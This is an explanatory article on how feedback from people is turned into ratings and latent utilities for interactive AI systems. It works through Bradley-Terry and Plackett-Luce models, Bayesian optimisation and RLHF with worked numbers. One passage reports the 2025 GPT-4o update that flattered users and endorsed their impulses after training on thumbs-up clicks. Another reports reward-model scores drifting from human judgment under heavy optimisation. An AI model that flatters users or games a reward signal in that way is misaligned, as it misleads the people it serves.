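# Ratings and Latent Utilities as Measures of User Feedback in Interactive AI Systems

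## What are the two ways to turn a user's feedback into a number?

Many AI systems improve by asking people what they think of the results. A photo editor may show a user several versions of a picture and adjust its settings to the user's choice, and a company that trains a chatbot may pay people to judge many thousands of answers. The software has to turn these opinions into numbers before an algorithm can use them, and it can do this in two ways. The person can rate an output on a scale, which gives a number directly. Or the person can pick the better of two outputs, or rank several, and a statistical model then estimates the scores that best explain those choices. Economists and statisticians call such a score a latent utility. It is a "utility" because it represents how much the person values the output, and "latent" because it is not observed.

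Either kind of number is collected in rounds. In each round, the system shows some outputs, a person judges them, and the system updates on the judgment before showing new ones. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) breaks the path from machine to person into finer steps. A system can generate far more outputs than anyone will look at, so it first selects a few, ideally the ones whose judgment would yield the most information. It then puts them into a form that a person can take in. Two short texts can be printed side by side, while two long programs may call for a second model that explains what each one does. The person then examines the outputs and answers. The layout of the screen can therefore affect the data as much as the algorithm does, and *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues,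 2026) treats measuring preferences as a matter of interface design first and modelling second.

### Four summaries, judged twice

Suppose a user wants a news article condensed, and the system offers four summaries, A, B, C and D. The user scores each one on a slider from 0 to 100, giving A 80, B 70, C 65 and D 20. These scores are direct ratings, which are numbers or scale points that a person assigns to one output at a time. Stars out of five are also ratings, and so is a thumbs-up, on a scale with two points. The user could instead put the same summaries in order from best to worst, as A, B, C, D. This is a ranking, an ordering of three or more outputs. With only two summaries, the user would be making a comparison, a judgment of which is better, and the interface might or might not allow a tie.

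A ranking implies a set of pairwise comparisons. The order A, B, C, D implies six, and a ranking of nine outputs implies 36. OpenAI used this when it built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, as Shi recounts, and the training software split each ranking into pairs. Ratings can also be sorted into a ranking, but the ratings cannot be recovered from the ranking. A user who rated four summaries 80, 70, 65 and 20 would produce the same ranking as a second user who disliked all four and rated them 30, 25, 12 and 10.

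Statisticians call data ordinal if they give only the order of the outputs, and cardinal if they also give the size of the gaps. The ranking is ordinal. The slider scores are cardinal if the user means the 45 points between C and D to show a much bigger difference than the 10 points between A and B.

Latent utilities are decimal numbers, but the gaps between them may not measure how strongly the user prefers one output to another. The usual model for comparisons is Bradley-Terry, in which the probability that one output beats another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings. Suppose we treat the user's one ranking as six comparisons and assume at the outset that utilities follow a standard normal distribution. A Bradley-Terry model then gives 0.80 for A, 0.26 for B, −0.26 for C and −0.80 for D. These utilities are almost evenly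 spaced because of the model's assumptions. The user's slider ratings put D far behind the rest, but the ranking doesn't include that information.

The number of outputs a user sees at once does not determine the kind of judgment the user makes. A display is pointwise if the user judges one output at a time, pairwise if the user judges two, and listwise if the user judges three or more. The user above had a listwise screen both times, first with four rating sliders and then with four summaries to order. The user could also have given the four ratings pointwise, on four screens in a row, but the numbers might have been different, because seeing outputs together encourages users to compare them even when they only have to rate them.

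Feedback recorded as a single integer can be a comparison rather than a rating. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale on which 1 means that answer A is much better than answer B, 3 means a tie and 5 means that B is much better. The integer records which answer the person prefers and the preference strength, which is how much better they judge that answer to be. It does not measure the quality of either answer alone.

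Indifference is easy to confuse with an incomplete preference. A user who finds B and C equally good is indifferent between them, while a user who cannot judge C because it depends on a technical point they don't understand has an incomplete preference. If a slider has no "I don't know" box, a mark in the middle can mean either.

### What each signal leaves out

A rating measures how good the user thinks an output is, as well as how it ranks. The 20 for D shows that the user thinks D is bad, not only that it came last. Ratings are weak because people use the scale inconsistently. One user's 70 may be another's 50, and a single user's 70 may change in meaning over an afternoon. Gajos, in *Beyond Feature Relevance*, warned that people rate inconsistently unless something grounds the scale, and found pairwise questions much more robust, though they required a new learning algorithm. When people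 score each output without seeing the others, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, outputs of similar quality, such as B and C, are also hard to tell apart.

A comparison is easier for a user to give than a rating, but it provides less information. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every utility leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone can leave the overall level of utility uncertain, however many are collected. For example, a user who compares two bad summaries still picks one of them. An algorithm that learns from comparisons may explore by showing a user two unappealing options, and it will get a usable answer while the user loses patience. Lambert similarly notes that the preferred answer in a pair of training examples may be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

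Ratings give an absolute level, but people report it unreliably. People find comparisons easier to make, though a comparison shows only which output they prefer, not how good either one is. Whether comparisons are more reliable is open to some dispute. *RLHF Deciphered* cites research in which annotators agreed with one another no better when they compared outputs than when they rated them.

### Tuning a system for one person, or training it on many

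Bayesian optimisation finds the best settings of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or effort, such as a person's attention. It starts from a prior belief about how quality depends on the settings and revises that belief after each observation. It then chooses the next trial by weighing unexplored regions against those likely to beat the best result so far (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*). The belief is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2025) mentions applications to exoskeletons, wearable devices and design tools. Ou and colleagues used the method to tune four settings of a text summariser, including summary length and the randomness of the wording. The settings were sampled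 almost at random in the first four rounds and chosen by the optimiser from the fifth, and users stopped when satisfied or after 20 rounds. A Gaussian process can be fitted directly to ratings. When users only compare or rank, it models a latent utility instead, and the method is called preferential Bayesian optimisation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on the judgments of many people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in three steps. People picked the better of two summaries. A neural network, the reward model, learned from those choices to score any summary. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its summaries scored highly. The reward model's score is a latent utility, except that the network can also compute it for summaries nobody has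 judged. Ratings can also train a reward model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits the score to the rating by minimising the squared error, and fits comparisons by penalising the model when it gives the actual winner a low probability. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary information.

The two settings differ in scale and in who does the judging. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, whereas one user tunes a summariser in at most 20 rounds. A round of RLHF may also be a large batch of work, as when Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) shows why neither preferential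 Bayesian optimisation nor RLHF simply replaces the other. Preferential Bayesian optimisation needs few questions because it chooses them carefully, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of their number. On a test problem with ten parameters, it ran out of memory after 650 questions, while a version of RLHF that also selects its questions completed all 4,000. Standard RLHF can handle language models but needs a lot of data. The person who tunes a summariser receives the result, whereas in RLHF paid annotators often judge on behalf of users they will never meet.

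### Training signal and yardstick

In both settings, the number can serve as training data, from which the optimiser or the reward model learns what to change, and as the evaluator's measure of whether people get better results in the tenth round than in the first. Lambert observes that when a chatbot asks users to choose between two answers, the developer may train future models on the choices or use them only to evaluate current ones.

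An optimiser can sometimes learn from a signal that doesn't let an evaluator measure progress. Suppose the user ranks summaries A to D in the first round and four new ones, E to H, in the fifth. The optimiser can learn from both rankings, but the evaluator can't tell from them whether E is better than A, because each ranking has a first and a last place whatever the quality of the summaries. To connect the rankings, the evaluator needs an anchor, such as a summary that the user ranks in both rounds. With the slider, the evaluator can at least check whether the fifth-round average is higher than the first-round average of 58.75, provided that the user still means the same thing by 70.

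Ou and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked progress over rounds. They plotted users' own ratings for interfaces with sliders, and the utility inferred by the optimiser for comparisons and pure rankings. A rise in the inferred curve means that the model predicts higher user satisfaction, but the model alone cannot confirm that the user is more satisfied.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a reward model's scores can diverge from people's preferences. They optimised several language models to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions, so the score was no longer a usable measure of summary quality.

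For their main results, the team therefore had people compare each model's summaries with human-written references. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. These percentages come from comparisons, but they can be used to score different models because the references stay the same. The team also collected ratings from 1 to 7, and their larger feedback-trained model scored 7 overall on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later project on summarising whole books, similarly collected ratings alongside comparisons, using the ratings for evaluation and diagnosis because they reflect absolute quality.

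Fresh human judgments do not help much if they share the bias of the training signal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, with measures that included the same kind of clicks and side-by-side preferences. The results looked good, and OpenAI relied on them even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

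## How is a utility computed from comparisons and rankings?

The statistical models that turn choices into utilities go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes varies slightly around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

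### From noisy impressions to a formula

Let a be the utility of summary A and b the utility of summary B. Each time the user looks at A, the impression equals a plus some random noise, and the impression of B equals b plus some noise of its own. The user picks A if its impression is the higher of the two. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with a mean of a − b and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. If the noise has standard deviation s for A and t for B, the chance that the difference is positive is

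P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Thurstone went through five cases, each simpler than the last. In the simplest, Case V, the noise is equally large for every item and its standard deviation serves as the unit of measurement. A user who picks A in 75% of comparisons then puts A 0.95 units above B.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other standard model in 1952, having independently rediscovered a formula that Ernst Zermelo had used to rate chess players in the late 1920s. They gave each item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins is its share of the pair's total strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. The utility is the natural logarithm of the strength, which gives

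P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The second version is the logistic function of the difference a − b. It also follows from Thurstone's reasoning if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread has a logistic distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a psychological argument for each kind of noise. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the noise is close to normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, the noise typically approaches a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

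In practice, the choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V makes little difference. Suppose a user picks A over B in 75% of comparisons, and B over C in 75%. Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, and Case V predicts 91%. It would take thousands of comparisons of A with C to tell which was right. Bradley-Terry is easier to compute because its formula needs no integral. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives this and the models' nearly identical estimates as reasons for preferring it. The two models' utilities are in different units, however. A gap of 1 means one standard deviation of noise in Case V, and odds of winning of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in Bradley-Terry.

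### Fitting the utilities

Suppose the user compares A and B four times and picks A three times. If p is the chance that A wins, the probability of this particular sequence of choices is p³(1 − p). That is 0.063 if p is 0.5 and 0.073 if p is 0.9, and it peaks at 0.105 when p is 0.75. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the value of p that makes the observed data most probable, which here is 0.75. The odds are then three to one, and the fitted gap in utility is ln 3, about 1.10. The data determine only this gap, not the level of either utility.

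With more outputs, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and looks for the utilities that make the product as large as possible. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, analyses a simple procedure that Zermelo already knew:

1. Give every item the same strength.
2. For each opponent an item has met, divide the number of comparisons between the two by the sum of their current strengths, and add up the results.
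3. Divide the item's number of wins by that total to get its new strength.
4. Repeat until the strengths stop changing.

Beating a strong opponent raises an item's strength more than beating a weak one does, because a strong opponent adds less to the total in the second step.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the procedure to a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Version 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons, and version 1 won only 66 of 251. With version 1's utility set to 0, the utilities are 0.28 for version 4, 0.75 for version 3 and 1.57 for version 2. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but their results against the other two imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Bradley also found that, over all the pairs, the differences between the model's predictions and the data were no larger than chance would explain. For example, the model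 predicts 24 wins for version 1 over version 2, and the actual number was 28.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the choices are independent. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that comparisons made by the same person may be dependent. When a system adapts to one user, all the comparisons come from that user.

### An output that always wins

If A beats B four times out of four, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the gap between their utilities. The probability of the data is p⁴, which keeps rising as the gap grows and p approaches 1. A gap of 3 gives 0.82 and a gap of 5 gives 0.97. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.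 Hunter had to drop four of the 87 drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season before fitting the model because they finished last in every race they entered.

This problem arises constantly in interactive systems, because the first output in a single ranking beats all the others, which always violates Ford's condition. Adding a prior, such as the standard normal distribution assumed for the four news summaries, solves it. The software multiplies the probability of the data by the prior probability of the utilities, and because the prior makes extreme utilities improbable, the product peaks at finite values. Machine-learning engineers get the same effect by adding a penalty on the squared size of the utilities. The table shows the gap between A and B with and without a standard normal prior on each utility.

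| Result | Gap by maximum likelihood | Gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| A wins 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| A wins 30 of 40 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| A wins 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.48 |
| A wins 40 of 40 | infinite | 3.18 |

The prior pulls the estimate well below ln 3 when there are four comparisons, but hardly affects it when there are forty. A person who tunes a system in a dozen rounds provides few comparisons, so the utilities depend noticeably on the prior the designer happened to choose.

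Reward models have a version of the same problem. The penalty for each observed choice is the negative logarithm of its Bradley-Terry probability, which is 0.69 if the network scores two answers equally and 0.29 if it scores the preferred answer 1.10 higher. The penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, and an answer that annotators saw only once has either won or lost all its comparisons. The network computes every score with the same weights, so it cannot adjust each score independently, but developers may still need to stop training early or penalise large scores to keep the gaps from growing.

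### Ties

Bradley-Terry has no place for a user who finds two outputs equally good. Roger Davidson added one in 1970 by making the tie a third outcome. In Davidson's model, which Hunter sets out along with a fitting method, the probabilities are in the ratio

A wins : B wins : tie = eᵃ : eᵇ : θ√(eᵃeᵇ)

The number θ measures how readily the user declares a tie, and the software estimates it together with the utilities. If θ is 1, two outputs of equal utility tie a third of the time. If θ is still 1 but A has three times the strength of B, the ratio of A wins to B wins to ties is 3 : 1 : 1.73, so A wins 52% of comparisons, B wins 17% and 30% are ties. A still wins three quarters of the comparisons that produce a winner. In an older model by Rao and Kupper, which is closer to Thurstone's idea, the judge perceives the difference with some error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is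 below a threshold.

A cruder method counts each tie as half a win for both sides. Cattelan tried it on a survey in which 303 students in Vienna chose where they would rather spend a semester, comparing six universities two at a time. London's estimated utility was 0.98 above that of Stockholm, the least popular choice, under the half-win method and 1.00 above it under a Thurstone model with a threshold for ties. The other estimates differed by 0.005 or less between the two methods. The half-win method was good enough for estimating utilities in this survey, but it cannot predict how often ties will occur.

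The same survey casts some doubt on Davidson's formula, which uses one θ for all pairs. Under the formula, ties become more common only when two items are closer in utility, so dividing a pair's number of ties by the geometric mean of its two win counts should give roughly the same θ for every pair. The result is 0.20 for London and Paris, which tied 26 times, but 0.57 for Milan and Barcelona, which tied 67 times. Perhaps many students knew too little about Milan and Barcelona to choose. That would be an incomplete preference rather than indifference, but the survey recorded both as "no preference".

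### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The user picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, an output's chance of being the pick is its share of the total strength still available. For three outputs with utilities a, b and c,

P(A first, B second, C third) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) × eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ)

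If outputs A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The user picks A first with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. If the user names only the best output, the likelihood is only the first factor. For two outputs with utilities a and b, the formula becomes eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

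The two models also give the same probabilities for pairs within longer rankings. A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders of A, B and C: A, B, C (probability 0.486), A, C, B (0.179) and C, A, B (0.066). These add up to 0.731, the same probability that Bradley-Terry gives for two outputs one unit apart. Hunter proves that this holds for rankings of any length, so pairwise comparisons and rankings of different lengths can all be used to estimate one set of utilities.

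### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers, including OpenAI for InstructGPT, replace the Plackett-Luce likelihood with a Bradley-Terry model. They split each ranking into all its pairs and fit the model as if the user had made every comparison separately. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, this gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731, or 0.47, which is close to the correct Plackett-Luce value of 0.49. But it also assigns 13% of the total probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Separate comparisons can produce these results because the user forms new, possibly conflicting impressions each time, whereas in a ranking the user forms one impression of each output and sorts them.

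Treating the pairs from a ranking as independent overstates how much information the user has given. A ranking of nine outputs splits into 36 pairs, which could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders. The effect is visible even in the ranking of the four news summaries, where the split pairs gave utilities of 0.80, 0.26, −0.26 and −0.80, while Plackett-Luce with the same prior gives 0.59, 0.23, −0.15 and −0.68. The order is the same, but splitting increases the distance from first to last by about a quarter, because six supposedly separate observations outweigh the prior more easily than one ranking does.

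The simplification does little harm when there are many rankings and only the estimates are needed. The chance that A ranks above B is the same in both models, so if Plackett-Luce describes the user correctly, the win rates and utilities computed from the pairs converge to the true values as rankings accumulate. The software must keep every pair, though. If it kept only pairs of adjacent outputs, A would appear to beat B 70% of the time in the example above, instead of the true 73%. Splitting causes more trouble when an algorithm relies on the uncertainty of the estimates, for instance to decide what to show next. It can also distort the estimates when rankings differ in length, because a ranking of nine outputs supplies six times as many pairs as a ranking of four.

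Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested both methods on simulated robot tasks. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranked sets of three to five camera images by how far the task had progressed. The team trained reward models on such rankings, either with the Plackett-Luce likelihood or after splitting them into pairs. In two of the three tasks, one or the other of these methods had the highest average success rate, so the choice of likelihood was not decisive. In the theoretical work the team cites, one result is that keeping rankings whole uses the data more efficiently as the data grow, but another group found that splitting was faster and worked better in its experiments. The rankings in this test came from a model, and people may make different kinds of errors.

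### When one number per output is too few

All these models give each output a single utility, which can hide disagreement between judges. Bradley reports an experiment by Bradley and Terry in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The first taster liked diet 1 least, preferring it in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second liked it best, preferring it in seven. Their combined data put diet 1 slightly behind the others and showed no clear effect of diet. Thurstone had foreseen this problem and thought it safe to pool judges only "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

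One person can also judge by more than one standard. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food tests well. When it fitted poorly, one or more products often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed people whenever they compared those products. For example, a user might judge two summaries by their accuracy, but judge any pair that includes a joke by whether the joke is funny.

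Another difficulty is that some outputs produce more varied impressions than others. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, so Bradley-Terry would make the gap from A to B equal to the gap from B to C. But the noise in the impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B, so the real gap from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B. Comparing A with C directly would hardly reveal the mistake, because C wins 84% of the time and Bradley-Terry predicts 86%.

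*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single number with a probability distribution over quality scores for each answer. A wide distribution indicates uncertainty, and a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every answer has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape.

### Circular preferences

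If outputs have utilities, preferences must be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the odds to multiply, so if A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at odds of three to one, A must beat C at odds of nine to one.

Groups can break this rule even when every member is consistent. Suppose one user ranks three summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Each summary wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is always two to one. Fang and colleagues explain that the model has too few parameters to fit every pair's win rate. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, each of which could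 have its own win rate, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine independent gaps between utilities to fit them.

An occasional cycle in one user's comparisons is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If three items have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, separate comparisons of the three pairs would form a cycle 13% of the time through noise alone. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two possible directions of a cycle are equally likely under the model. If a user's cycles nearly always run in the same direction, noise is a poor explanation, and the user may really have circular preferences.

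### Near-duplicate outputs

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available. The Plackett-Luce model is built on this assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails when some of the outputs are nearly the same, which often happens as an optimiser converges on the settings a user likes.

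Suppose a user likes a bulleted summary, A, and a narrative summary, B, equally well, and the system adds B2, which is B with one word changed. With three equal utilities, Plackett-Luce predicts that each summary will come first a third of the time. But the user is still choosing between bullets and narrative, so they rank A first half the time and last the other half. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which a model wrongly predicts that painting half of a city's buses a new colour will make some drivers switch to the bus.

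The estimated utility of A now depends on how the system collects and processes the judgments. If the user only picks the best of the three, A gets half the picks and the narrative summaries get a quarter each, so Plackett-Luce puts A 0.69 above them. If the user gives full rankings, Plackett-Luce puts A 0.25 below them, because the model counts the second narrative summary's wins over A as new evidence against A. Splitting the rankings into pairs correctly gives a gap of zero, since A beats each narrative summary exactly half the time.

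Comparisons do not always avoid the problem, though. Suppose B2 corrects a spelling mistake in B. The user picks B2 over B 95% of the time because it is obviously better, but still chooses about evenly between the bulleted summary, A, and either narrative summary. No set of Bradley-Terry utilities can fit these choices, because if A and B have equal utility, B2 must also beat A 95% of the time. The formula fails because the user's impressions of B and B2 are not independent. A user in the mood for narrative likes both more, and this shared variation cancels out when the user compares them with each other. Thurstone's full equation included a correlation between the two impressions for such cases. But a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone held it constant or set it to zero. The standard Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models have no such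 term.

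## How is the estimate updated from round to round?

After each judgment, the software revises its estimates and chooses what to show next. With ratings, both steps are simple enough to do by hand in the first round.

### A round with ratings

Suppose a system is looking for the summary length that suits one user, who rates each summary from 0 to 100. Before the first round, the designer sets the Gaussian process's prior, for example that a summary of any length will be worth about 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The designer also picks a kernel, a formula for how closely the quality of two outputs is related. Under the squared exponential kernel, which Brochu and colleagues call a very popular choice, the correlation between the quality of two summaries whose lengths differ by d words is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). If the designer sets ℓ to 50 words, the correlation is 0.73 for summaries 40 words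 apart and 0.14 for summaries 100 words apart. The designer also allows for noise in the ratings, say with a standard deviation of 10.

The user gives a 100-word summary 70. For a summary of any other length, let c be its covariance with the rated one, which is 20² times the correlation between them. The update is then

estimate = 50 + c / (20² + 10²) × (70 − 50)

variance = 20² − c² / (20² + 10²)

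The estimate for the 100-word summary rises to 66 rather than 70, because the model treats part of the difference as noise. Estimates for summaries of similar length also rise, but by less. When there are several ratings, the same calculation uses the covariance matrix of all the rated outputs.

The software now scores each possible next length by its expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the new summary would beat the best estimate so far, μ⁺, counting any shortfall as zero. If the model's estimate for a length is μ with standard deviation s, and Z = (μ − μ⁺)/s, then

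expected improvement = (μ − μ⁺) Φ(Z) + s φ(Z)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

| Next summary | Estimate | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words again | 66.0 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 140 words | 61.6 | 15.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 words | 52.2 | 19.9 | 2.9 |

The 140-word summary is the most promising of the three. Its estimate is four points below the 100-word summary's, but uncertain enough that the 140-word summary could easily turn out better. The 200-word summary's estimate is even more uncertain, but the summary would have to beat that estimate by 14 points to match the 100-word summary.

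The 3.6 in the first row is an artefact, since a summary cannot improve on itself. The formula treats the best estimate as a known target, but noisy ratings leave it uncertain. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises against using the standard formula with noisy scores, though it notes that engineers often do so anyway and that this may be fine in practice. It also recommends choosing the setting with the best estimate at the end of the search, rather than the one with the best single score, which may have been lucky.

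Suppose the system shows the 140-word summary and the user gives it 75. The estimate for 140 words becomes 71. The estimate for 100 words also rises from 66 to 68 because the two lengths are correlated. The user's rating of 70 stays in the log unchanged.

### A round with comparisons

For a comparison of two outputs x and y with utilities f(x) and f(y), the software usually uses Thurstone's Case V, which gives

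P(x beats y) = Φ( (f(x) − f(y)) / (√2 σ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each impression.

This likelihood makes the update harder. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, so a normal prior and normal rating noise give a normal posterior, which the formulas above describe exactly. But updating on a comparison multiplies the prior by Φ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If x won, this keeps most of the probability where f(x) is well above f(y) and removes most of it where f(x) is well below. The posterior is therefore lopsided, and no simple formula gives its mean and variance at every setting.

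Most software therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied to this problem in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find the utilities with the highest posterior probability, given all the answers so far.
2. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the probability curves at that peak.
3. Replace the lopsided posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature.

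The posterior mean at round t is the model's estimate of each output's utility given all answers through round t. Under the Laplace approximation, the mean for outputs the user has compared equals the peak of the posterior. The Gaussian process extends the estimate from these outputs to all the others.

The approximation loses little accuracy in small examples. In the Bradley-Terry model with an independent standard normal prior on each utility, if A beats B once, the posterior peaks at 0.34 for A and −0.34 for B, while the exact means are 0.36 and −0.36. When more accuracy is needed, software can draw random samples from the true posterior, as *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) does. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists another option, expectation propagation, which also fits a normal distribution but uses a different criterion.

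Ratings and comparisons also differ in how much certainty each answer adds. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that under the usual noise model, a rating adds a fixed amount of precision. The amount a comparison adds depends on the estimated utilities. If A was almost certain to beat B, learning that it did adds very little.

The same update can be used for more than tuning continuous settings. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses it to match a user to one of a fixed set of language models. Because the prior links the models, an answer about two of them can shift the estimates for the rest. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends the update to users who pick one or more favourites from a set of images. Reward models have far too many parameters for the full calculation, so Cercola and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation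 only to the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and treat the layers below it as fixed.

### Choosing the next pair

Expected improvement doesn't carry over well from ratings to comparisons. Once an output has beaten many others, the model is fairly sure of its utility, so the formula gives little value to showing it again. That is sensible with ratings, because rating the favourite a second time adds little information. With comparisons, however, comparing a new output with the favourite is one of the main ways to find out whether the new one is any good. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem on a simulated task with one setting, where expected improvement soon stopped including the best value, 0.5, in its pairs. The paper also proves that in some problems the method never closes the gap to the best output, however many comparisons the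 user makes.

Their alternative is to show the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. For two outputs, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, give the formula

EUBO(x, y) = E[max(f(x), f(y))] = Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s) + μ(y)

where Δ = μ(x) − μ(y) is the difference between the two estimates and s is the standard deviation of f(x) − f(y).

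For example, suppose the current favourite has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A close variation on it has an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an untested style has an estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If the three utilities are independent, EUBO is 1.25 for the favourite and the untested style, 1.17 for the variation and the untested style, and 1.10 for the favourite and the variation, so the system shows the favourite next to the untested style. Two poor but uncertain outputs, each with an estimate of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, would score only −0.44. Using EUBO, the system can therefore explore without asking the user to choose between two outputs they will probably dislike.

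Lin and colleagues derive the rule from a reasonable goal, which is to recommend the best single output after asking one more question. They prove that if the user always picks the better of two outputs, a pair that maximises EUBO is the best possible question. If the user makes mistakes, the pair's value falls short of the best achievable with an error-free user by at most 0.43 times the standard deviation of the noise in one impression.

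The guarantee covers only one question ahead, so the evidence for longer searches comes from tests. In simulations of up to 150 questions, Astudillo and colleagues found that EUBO beat the rival methods on all but one problem when each question offered two outputs. The search progressed faster when the simulated user picked the best of four outputs. The simulated users followed the same kind of choice model that the software assumed, so the tests provide little evidence of how well EUBO works with people whose choices don't fit that model.

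### Later answers change earlier utilities

An output's utility can change even if the user never sees that output again. After A beats B in the example above, the utilities are 0.34 for A and −0.34 for B. The system then introduces C, and C beats A. The new utilities are 0.40 for C, 0 for A and −0.40 for B. A has fallen by 0.34, although it was not compared with B again and the user has not said that A got worse. B has fallen too, although the user did not see it in this round. The only evidence about B is its loss to A, so when the estimate for A drops, the estimate for B drops with it.

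Suppose that in a third round D beats C. The table shows the utilities after each round.

| Summary | After A beats B | After C beats A | After D beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0 | −0.06 |
| B | −0.34 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| C | | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| D | | | 0.41 |

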